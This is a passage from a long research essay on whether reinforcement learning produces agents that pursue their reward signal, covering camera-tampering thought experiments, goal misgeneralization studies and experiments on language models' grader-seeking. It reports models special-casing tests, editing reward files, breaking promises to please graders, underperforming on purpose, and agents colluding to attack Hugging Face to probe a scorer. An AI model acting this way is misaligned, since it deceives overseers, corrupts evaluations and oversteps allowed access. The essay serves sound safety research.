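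In the original tests, some methods beat simple baselines on most of the four collections, but none detected tampering perfectly. The text examples also lack an agent trying to succeed, so *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* recommends training a policy and measuring directly whether it achieves the outcome, as well as building better benchmarks and techniques. An agent under training would search for tampering that the detector misses, so a detector that catches most of the fixed examples might catch far less of the agent's tampering.

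## What goal training on reward produces

Cohen's argument concerns an agent that predicts how much reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the most. Developers rarely program such an agent directly. They usually start with a neural network and adjust its weights to make behavior that earned reward more likely. The resulting network gets a lot of reward in training, but it may not be trying to get reward, and it may have no hypothesis about where reward comes from.

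### Reward as a way of changing the agent

Alex Turner made this objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He predicts that deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) won't produce agents whose main goal is the reward signal itself. He also thinks reward is better understood as a tool for shaping the network, because changing the network is all it does. Researchers often treat it instead as a measure of how good an outcome is.

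Sutton's reward hypothesis, that a reward signal could express any goal, leaves open which goal training on reward produces. Bowling and colleagues infer from it that a system that achieved everything we mean by goals would have to maximise expected reward "at least implicitly". A robot that cares only about picking up litter maximises reward implicitly as long as picking up litter earns it. Turner's prediction is about what the robot would do if it could pick up litter or get reward, but not both. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the magic box example, a reward optimizer would prefer a 1 on a sheet of paper to a better world that the camera can't see.

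REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the kind Turner has in mind, shows why he doubts that training produces such agents. After each action it changes the network's weights $\theta$ by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent took in situation $s_t$, $G_t$ is the return that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A high return makes the action more likely in similar situations. The return appears in this rule but not in the policy $\pi_\theta$, which turns a situation into probabilities of actions. So the network can choose actions without ever receiving or predicting a reward.

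Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts litter in a bin. The network's processing at those moments probably concerns litter, bins and arm movements, so the updates strengthen that processing. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would mainly make the robot more likely to press it again. A robot that cares about picking up litter has a reason to avoid this, because it would then pick up less litter. An agent that protects its present reward function reasons in the same way. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its goals, so it could come into conflict with people even if it didn't want reward.

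Theorems show that some reinforcement learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, because the agent would have to try everything. If they did hold for people, anyone who would find cocaine very rewarding would eventually cross the world to take it. A robot that takes one step per second and presses the button by chance once in a billion steps would take about 32 years on average to make a first press that training could strengthen. If it pressed the button early in training, it might well form a habit, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do.

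He responds similarly to the argument that training selects agents for high reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. This is observational equivalence again, but here the training process, rather than the agent, can't distinguish the possibilities.

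Turner does describe one way an agent could become a reward optimizer. If somebody eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with thoughts about where the pizza shop is. He expects capable agents to have this sort of desire for reward, but a fairly weak one.

In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. He had already accepted in the original essay that AIXI would maximise reward, with fatal results for people, but argued that real systems do not become like AIXI as they improve. Cohen's assumptions describe an agent much more like AIXI, so the two disagree mainly about which kind of agent advanced training will produce.

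### Learning the goal during the task

On Hear This Idea, Cohen answered the objection by returning to the agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. In each new game, the agent has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. Cohen suggested dropping the word "reward" and talking about this observation instead. The observation reaches the agent through a physical process that the agent could interfere with. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get it.

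Turner partly anticipates the point about games in his essay. If an agent trains on many tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, thinking about reward may help with all of them, while each special skill helps with only one. Training would then strengthen thinking about reward more often than any one special skill. He adds that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks.

A trained network can also learn from reward by itself, even if a model-free algorithm trained it. Suppose one lever gives a reward 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two occasionally swap. A simple network with no input can only learn to favour one lever, and after a swap it will keep pulling the wrong one until further training changes its weights. If the network instead has a memory and receives its own past choices and rewards as input, the same training can produce a network that tracks which lever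 is probably better. If this network starts by assigning a 99% probability to the left lever being better, each failure on that lever divides the odds by 4. After four failures in a row, the odds have gone from 99 to 1 in favour to about 2.6 to 1 against, and the network switches levers without any change to its weights.

In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks with memory on similar problems. Even with their weights fixed, the networks explored new sets of levers and settled on good ones. Turner's restriction to model-free algorithms therefore doesn't guarantee his conclusion, because such an algorithm may produce a network that itself works out how to get reward.

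Such a network still may not be a reward optimizer in his sense. In the lever game, a high payout and a good lever nearly always go together, so the network could be seeking either. One would have to offer it a fake payout to find out which. Cohen's reply has the same gap. An agent that must treat the score as evidence about its goal need not have the score as its goal, just as a nurse needs a thermometer but doesn't want a particular reading. Whether the agent pursues the score itself depends on its prior, or on whatever serves as a prior in a neural network.

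Language models complicate Turner's case further, because they are pretrained on text about reward, training and buttons before any reinforcement learning starts. In 2022 he said that he hadn't analysed the effect of pretraining. In 2025 he added that he had failed to see that pretraining would let a network think about reward early in training. He also said that training on people's ratings may well strengthen such thoughts, but he considers this an empirical question.

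### "It just wants to win"

Some people would say that a chess program wants to win, while Cohen would say it believes that reward comes from winning. He told the podcast Hear This Idea that the two descriptions mean the same thing if the program is convinced of this. He prefers his version because it shows how strong a prior the program needs and lets us ask when training would produce one.

He treats an assistant that works for praise in the same way. Perhaps the only hypothesis it ever considers is that reward comes from hearing "perfect, that's great". One could say it wants praise and doesn't care about reward, but it could still tamper with the microphone. So an agent that doesn't care about the reward signal may still care about something much closer to that signal than the user's satisfaction is.

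But Cohen's translation works only if the agent is completely certain. If an agent considers the distal hypothesis $2^{60}$ times as probable as the proximal one, a deliberate test would never be worthwhile, but smudges on the camera lens could still provide evidence by accident. If each smudge divides the odds by 99, then after ten of them the agent will consider the proximal hypothesis more probable and start to take an interest in the camera. An agent that wants a high number on the box would learn the same fact from those ten smudges, and it would clean the lens.

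More training could change that agent too, but by a different process. An update after a smudge strengthens whatever the agent was doing at the time, which may have nothing to do with the lens. To acquire a habit of smudging lenses, the agent would probably have to smudge one itself.

### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments with small agents have shown that training can produce a goal that is neither the reward signal nor the intended world state. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on computer-generated video games and then changed one feature of the games:

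| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is somewhere else | Usually ran to the end and ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is somewhere else | Went to the corner |
| Maze with shapes | The target is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
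| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The agents kept their skills in every test. In CoinRun they still avoided enemies and obstacles on the way to the wrong place, so Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation rather than a breakdown. The right-hand end happened to be where the coin was during training, but unlike the camera or the wire, it isn't a link in the chain from the coin to the reward. So a trained agent might pursue things other than the links in Cohen's table.

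Success rates can be misleading here because the coin often lies on the agent's route. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got the coin more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The CoinRun agent may not even have had a single goal. PPO trains two components, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to being near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Its values were highest when the agent was touching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the actor had been aiming for the position the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where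 it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

Cohen expects more advanced agents to make this mistake less often. He thinks a sensible agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible and switch at once if no reward came. He pointed out that in some of the experiments the agent can't see its reward during the test, so it can't tell when to switch.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that could observe its own past reward. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and in training a partner showed it the right one. The researchers then paired it with a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent could have noticed that it was losing points and started to explore. Instead it kept following the partner and accumulating negative reward, although standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.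 Cohen could fairly reply that this shows how limited the agent was, and that practice with unreliable partners would teach it to watch the reward. Even so, showing an agent its reward is evidently not enough to make the agent use it.

Another of their experiments shows how a network's goal differs from a belief based on evidence. An agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters hit it. It could pick up shields for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept favoring shields over apples after it had destroyed the monsters. The case is a poor comparison for the distal and proximal hypotheses, because the agent had never received a reward for picking up a shield, and so the training data contained evidence against "shields are rewarding". A Bayesian learner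 would have used this evidence. Training put little pressure on the network to do so, because an agent that always preferred shields did well enough in short episodes. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't make the mistake.

### More varied training

A little variety in training can make a large difference. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training has so little variety that an agent can learn the wrong goal.

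They call a training level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and do badly by the right one. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible average return an agent can be and still count as well trained, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1. They prove that if

$$\alpha \leq \varepsilon$$

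then some agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still counts as well trained. For example, if the cheese is out of its corner in one maze in a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the optimum might never correct this.

They propose training on the levels where the agent does worst compared with the best possible agent for that level. An agent that ignores the cheese will do worst when the cheese has moved, so it will get more of those levels. They prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum by this standard will also be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any other mixture of the same levels. In their tests, existing methods based on this idea resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on random levels, although they sometimes failed.

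This result suggests that the method could teach an agent in the magic box case to cover the camera. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward supports the intended goal in the distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in such unusual cases. Suppose some levels let the agent reach the camera, and the reward comes through that camera. An agent that leaves it alone gets 0.7 when it could have got 1. Because the measured reward is 0.3 below what was possible, the method would supply more levels with reachable cameras until the agent learned to cover them. Training thorough enough to remove a preference for going right could also remove a preference for the real number on the box. To avoid this, the designers would have to calculate the reward from the box itself. They can do that in a simulator, where they have direct access to every object, but not in the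 physical world.

### Evolution as a training process

People who doubt that training produces reward optimizers often cite evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how successfully they and their relatives passed on their genes. Yet most people don't try to maximise it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that we came to care about things like food and love because these were easier to learn to pursue and gave more frequent feedback.

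On Hear This Idea, Cohen gave several reasons to think that artificial training will turn out differently from evolution. Evolution is slow and isn't very good at optimising. Humans are also still evolving, and after many more generations they might well pursue fitness more deliberately. And evolution selects only on what actually happens. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would take a great interest in sperm banks, but they haven't existed for long enough to affect which human motives survive. A developer with a learned model of the world could simulate such a situation and train an agent on it before it arose.

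Turner uses evolution to argue only that selecting for something doesn't always produce an agent that aims for it. One counterexample is enough to show that, and these replies don't refute it. The differences Cohen describes matter for the further question of whether we should expect artificial agents to be like us.

The point about simulation also weakens Turner's answer on exploration. A billion steps take 32 years at one step per second, but only 17 minutes on a computer that simulates a million steps per second. An agent could develop a preference for covering cameras in its simulated experience without touching a real one. This depends on what the learned model predicts when a sheet of paper blocks the camera. If nobody has ever covered the camera, the data can't determine that prediction, so it will reflect the model's prior. For agents that train on imagined experience, the choice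 between the distal and proximal hypotheses therefore matters even if the part of the agent that chooses actions has no hypotheses of its own.

### Rewards taken from the world

The dispute has become more practical now that prominent researchers propose giving reinforcement learning a larger role. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton predict that agents will learn mostly from their own experience. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as profits, exam results or energy use. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, and the combination would change over time in response to how satisfied the user reported being.

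Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies agents that learn the way he thinks brains do, replied that this would not give people control over a very capable agent. He argues that any combination of such measurements would reward something terrible if an agent pursued it hard enough, so choosing cleverly between combinations doesn't help. Making the user's satisfaction the overall goal doesn't help either, because the agent could raise it by pressuring or altering the user. Cohen's example of the typist leads to the same conclusion.

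But Byrnes doesn't think the agent would necessarily want its reward signal. In the agents he has in mind, a learned value function evaluates each plan before the agent carries it out, and reward changes the value function only afterwards. This is how he explains why some people refuse to try an addictive drug. The drug would be intensely rewarding, but they judge the plan by what they value now.

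Byrnes gives an example much like the camera one. An agent gets a reward whenever somebody presses a red button on the wall. He expects the agent to want the button pressed, and to take control of the button if it can. The agent understands that a wire runs behind the wall, but it needn't want to break through the wall and short the wire. If it did this once, its values would change and it would want to do it again.

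On this view, the agent's goal becomes something noticeable that has regularly come just before reward. With the magic box, that might be the display, which would be a good outcome. With the typist, it might be the keyboard. On Byrnes's account, then, the goal is less likely to be the final link in the chain, but not much more likely to be the intended world state. He thinks there is probably some reward function that would produce a kind and capable agent, but that nobody has found it.

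### What a desire is for

The experiments identify goals by behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well, and they explicitly don't require the system to represent the goal or want it. By this standard, an agent whose camera is out of reach has both the goal of improving the world and the goal of a high camera reading. To choose between these goals, we would need an account of what gives a desire its content, because the content determines what would satisfy the desire. For example, if the agent desires a high number on the box, a sheet of paper won't satisfy that desire.

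*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a representationalist account on which to desire something is to have an internal representation with that content and the right causal powers. This explains why behaviour isn't enough for desire, but it doesn't explain what gives the representation its content. Philosophers who have tried to explain that have often started from reward.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske took the basic kind of desire to be a state that makes some outcome reinforcing, and what is desired is that outcome. If pressing a lever gives a hungry rat food, the rat becomes more likely to press it again, but food has little effect on a rat that has just eaten. On Dretske's account, the hungry rat wants food because its hunger makes food reinforcing.

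Dretske didn't consider anything like the camera case. His theory seems to favour the signal, because the learning depends on the number the agent receives. The agent's behaviour gets little reinforcement if the box shows 0.9 but the agent receives 0.2, and a lot if the numbers are swapped. This reasoning would also imply that the rat wants some event in its own brain and not food, which Dretske can't have intended. He could reply that food reinforced the rat's behaviour in its actual history, but so did everything between the food and the brain.

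Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and later with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. A person treats something as a reward when representing it as happening tends to produce a reward signal in their brain. If seeing that a friend is happy contributes to this signal, the person desires the friend's happiness and not the signal, although the signal is what makes it a desire.

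This theory doesn't directly settle the camera case either, but it suggests that the answer depends on how the agent works inside. In Everitt and colleagues' design, the reward function scores the agent's beliefs, so a belief that the number on the box is high produces the reward. The agent therefore desires a high number on the box. In Cohen's agent, the output of the character-recognition software produces the reward. If that output represents the box, the agent desires a high number on the box, and if it represents the image, the agent desires a certain kind of image. Schroeder and Arpaly's theory therefore has to be combined with a theory of perceptual content to answer the question. It also seems to imply that the CoinRun agent never desired anything for its own sake, because the game computed the reward from the position of the coin and not from anything the agent represented.

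The agent's value estimates may not reveal its desires. In CoinRun, they favored the wall, while the agent's actions were directed past it. This is a problem for looking to value estimates even though, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* notes, how much a person values an outcome, all things considered, corresponds to the value function and not to the reward.

Nicholas Shea's *Reward Prediction Error Signals Are Meta-Representational* (2014) concerns a signal that many learning algorithms use and that some dopamine neurons appear to carry. It measures how far the latest experience differed from what the agent expected:

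$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

Here $V$ is the agent's estimate of the return from a state. If the agent expected 0.7, receives 1 and expects nothing afterwards, the error is 0.3. Shea argues that this signal is about the agent's own estimate, and that its content is both that the estimate was too low and that the system should raise it. His account doesn't imply anything about whether the agent wants a high number on the box or on the camera. But it helps explain why learning can't correct the agent, since the error is 0.3 whether the 1 came from the box or from a sheet of paper.

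Patrick Butlin has applied this kind of philosophy to artificial systems. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to how an output affects later inputs. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), he adds that a system that uses a model to search ahead may act for reasons. These arguments support attributing goals to such systems, but they don't establish which link in the chain a goal concerns.

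Millikan's theory gave the most convincing reason to say that the dragonfly's signal is about a mosquito, but applied to a reinforcement learner, a case Millikan did not discuss, it supports the proximal content of the agent's goal. Under the theory, the content of the dragonfly's signal depends on what had to be there for the dragonfly to eat, which was the mosquito and not the light. For a trained agent, success in training means receiving a high number. Training would have strengthened the agent's behaviour if the number was high in the memory cell and low on the box, but not if it was low in the cell and high on the box.

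The difference is that a mosquito feeds the dragonfly, whereas a better world benefits the agent only through the reward number. That would change if developers kept only the agents that had really improved the world, such as those whose patients were still alive ten years later, whatever reward the agents had recorded. The patients' survival would then help explain why those agents and their goals still existed, much as the mosquito helps explain why the dragonfly and its goal do. But the developers would have to find out which patients had survived, and an agent that could alter the medical records would also pass.

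## What trained language models show

A system's behaviour shows what it is aiming for only when its possible aims would lead it to act differently. For a language model, the possible aims are usually to get a high score and to produce the requested result. Developers train language models on tasks such as fixing a program, and a *grader*, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt. Normally a better result also gets a better score. A task can show which aim the model has only if something other than the requested result gets the best score and the model can tell, because a model that doesn't notice the grader's fault never has to choose between the two.

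Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, but one of the tests wrongly expects 3 when the inputs are 3 and 5. The model writes a function that makes an exception for those two inputs, and it passes. There are three possible explanations:

- *Pursuit of the score.* The model expects the exception to raise its score and adds it for that reason.
- *Habit.* Making tests pass earned reward in training, so the model does it, whatever it now expects the score to depend on.
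- *Misreading.* The model takes the test as evidence of what the user wants, perhaps because tests usually are.

A model that misreads the task is still aiming for the user's result but is wrong about what it is. A model with a habit may, like the CoinRun agent, be aiming for neither the score nor the result. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to change something and see what the model does:

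| Change | Pursuit of the score | Habit | Misreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else, while the user's wishes stay the same | Does what it thinks the grader now rewards | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
| The user explains that the test is wrong | Keeps the exception if the test still decides the score | Probably keeps the exception | Removes the exception |
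| A new way to raise the score appears, unlike any that training rewarded | Uses it | Ignores it | Uses it only if the user seems to want that |

The user's explanation may also change what the model expects the grader to check, so a model that then removes the exception might still be pursuing the score. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader is therefore more informative.

Training doesn't separate the explanations, because all three lead to the same code and the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) make the general point in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. They define a reward-seeking motivation as one that favours actions the model believes will lead to high reward. Like Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal, this one concerns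 only behaviour, and even a tendency to close every bracket the model has opened counts as a motivation.

### Rewarding models for cheating

Early experiments tested whether one kind of cheating leads to another. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) reported that models trained in settings that rewarded flattery and other simple cheats sometimes went on to edit the file that determined their own reward. The models could have learned a broad habit of exploiting whatever they could, or they could have treated editing the file as permitted. A narrow habit of flattery can't explain the edits, since the earlier training hadn't rewarded them.

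In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of reward hacking (cheating to get a higher score) in the kind of training that produces commercial models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that rewarding open cheating makes models misbehave in situations unlike the training tasks. The paper adds that this is partly prevented by *inoculation prompting*, which changes the prompt so that what the developers ask for is closer to what the grader rewards. If so, what a model learns from a rewarded cheat depends partly on whether it takes the cheat to be something the developers wanted, which a simple habit of repeating rewarded actions wouldn't explain.

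*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether teaching a model not to cheat protects it against later training that rewards cheating. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for anyone to modify. They first trained some copies to follow a written constitution with the rule "Never Game an Evaluation". They then trained these copies and the original model on programming tasks where cheating could earn reward.

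The experiment measured cheating with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. On one part of the benchmark, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The copies also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this training didn't reduce the cheating.

The results were different on a set of short writing tasks with exploitable scoring. In one, the model writes a thank-you note and can see from the prompt that its score depends on the number of phrases such as "grateful". On these tasks, the original model's cheating rose only slightly, and the copies still cheated less than it did. The larger effect on programming tasks is consistent with training having mostly produced habits tied to a kind of task, but also with a model that pursues the score mainly when it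 is programming. The copies' training makes it less likely that they cheated because they thought cheating was allowed, but they may still have taken the contradictory tests as the real specification.

### How cheating changes a measurement

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that recent leading models were cheating on its tasks. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

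METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
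| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each case. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. The standard method also depends on METR detecting the cheating, because any cheat it misses counts as a success.

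METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. This definition covers only the model's behavior, so it is compatible with all three explanations. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. A model that misreads tasks would be sensitive to wording, but so would a model that pursues the score and uses the wording to guess what the grader checks. Distinguishing between the two would require rewording a task to make the user's wishes clearer without changing the scoring.

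OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on such information.

### Reasoning about the grader

Many language models reason in writing before they act, and researchers can search this *chain of thought* for signs that a model is thinking about its score. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya did this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. They studied OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training.

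Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model is in. It became more common during o3's training, both in tests of engineering ability and in tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In the second kind of test, o3 wrote that it might be in such a test in 2% of attempts at first and 20.6% later, although its training hadn't included any such tests. In one environment, metagaming rose while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't just a result of longer reasoning. The model also began to search some environments for a grader.

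A model may think about its score without pursuing it. In one test, the model is asked to fill in a private survey and then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse it upgrades if its answers seem too power-seeking. As training went on, o3 considered a wider range of things that might earn reward in this test, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare across its training environments. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the chain of thought doesn't directly show why the model took misaligned actions.

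Their results therefore show that o3 increasingly had the thoughts a model would need in order to pursue its score, but those thoughts also fit the other two explanations. For example, a model might think about what a grader checks in order to work out what the user wants, much as a student might read a mark scheme to understand an exam question.

A chain of thought that doesn't mention the grader is equally hard to interpret. In one environment that pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, between the end of the training period that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and the release of o3. The later training may have given the model better reasons for behaving well, or taught it not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

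Researchers can also look for signs of the grader in a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarise two examples from system cards, Anthropic's published reports on its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. With Claude Fable 5, researchers weakened the network's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This second result is better evidence than a written thought because it indicates that the representation helped the model get reward. But the model might have been using the representation to understand its tasks.

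### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research or OpenAI, came closest to the ideal test. They changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed.

Telling a model what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect it is being tested. In one example, the model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. Researchers instead trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about a world in which the grader rewards a certain style of code. The documents never showed an AI system using that style to please a grader, so the model couldn't just imitate that behavior.

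The researchers' first attempts ran into the problem of misreading. They had trained three models, each to please a different party, and then used documents to teach the models what a single party preferred. Each model changed its behaviour by about the same amount whichever party the documents were about. For example, after reading that European law required a certain style, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership wanted that style too.

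So the researchers taught each model two opposite preferences at once. In one version, the grader rewards style $f$ and another party, such as the users, prefers the alternative. In a second version, the preferences are the other way round. If $R$ is the rate at which the model uses style $f$, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{other party prefers } f)$$

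where $\operatorname{logit} R$ is the logarithm of the odds, $R/(1-R)$. A positive $\Delta_f$ means that the model tends to side with the grader. A model with a fixed habit would write the same code in both versions and score 0, and one that wanted to please the users would score below 0.

The researchers tested this measure on the three models they had trained to please a known party. The measure mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

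They then applied the method to four stages of o3's training, again before any safety training. They used three harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's preference for the grader grew between the early and late stages, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less. If o3 had only become better at absorbing documents, those preferences should have grown too.

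A further experiment replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't complete its task without the tool. The table gives how often it broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

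Changing the models' beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early model and about 68 in the late one. Before reading the documents, the late model broke its promise almost as often as when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so it already behaved much as if it had that belief. The same pattern appeared in the environment with falsified records.

A fixed habit can't explain these results. Misreading the developers' wishes can't easily explain them either, because the documents described those wishes as the opposite of the grader's. In one chain of thought, the late model wrote that the leadership wanted honesty, that the grader would run the tests, and that its own plan was deception. It then carried out the plan.

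Misreading may still explain some cases in the style experiments. In another example, the model recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but didn't recall that the leadership preferred double ones, so it could have used single ones to please everybody. Højmark and colleagues chose both examples by hand and found that models often failed to recall the documents in some environments.

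They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by changing the test files. The researchers compared how often each model used a style when the grader preferred it and when another party did. This training raised the average difference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. A habit of changing test files wouldn't explain why these models used the grader's favourite style, because the documents didn't mention changing them. The cheating seems to have come with a more general tendency to do what graders reward, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

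The evidence that this tendency grows during ordinary training comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed more about the models than the intended beliefs.

Even a reliable positive result would leave some of Cohen's argument untested. Cohen's agent learns from the rewards it receives which link in the chain they depend on. Højmark and colleagues gave their models a belief about the grader and didn't need to show them any rewards. They found that a model may do what it thinks a grader rewards, but they didn't test whether a model would work out for itself how the score reaches it, or interfere with that process.

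### The score or something beyond it

Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek their grader's approval as an end in itself from models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. Their method can't show which kind a model is, since both kinds do what they think the grader rewards.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking seems a likely result of training because it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about how to reach some other goal. It adds that other goals that lead to success in training have the same advantages. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for all motivations that centre on doing well in training and evaluations. It describes current systems' cheating as somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

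Separating members of this family requires a case in which a high score has a bad consequence. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told o3 that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold. A model that aimed only for a high score would answer as well as it could. The released version of o3 showed misaligned behaviour, which in this test means doing badly on purpose, in 10.8% of attempts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment or for the model's abilities at least partly motivated this. o3 apparently gave up score for something else in those attempts, but not in most.

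### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Investigators could read what the agents had written, although the test wasn't an experiment about motives. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

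In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. The agents soon found another way to produce the correct strings. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their records to see how they had obtained the strings. So they looked for ways to alter their records or tamper with the scorer, and hoped to learn more about how the scorer worked from data at Hugging Face.

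The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, and the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the strings. Agents with a simple habit of submitting whatever answer passes would have done that and nothing more. Instead, hundreds of agents worked to get around a check that didn't exist, which strongly suggests that their beliefs about the scorer guided their actions.

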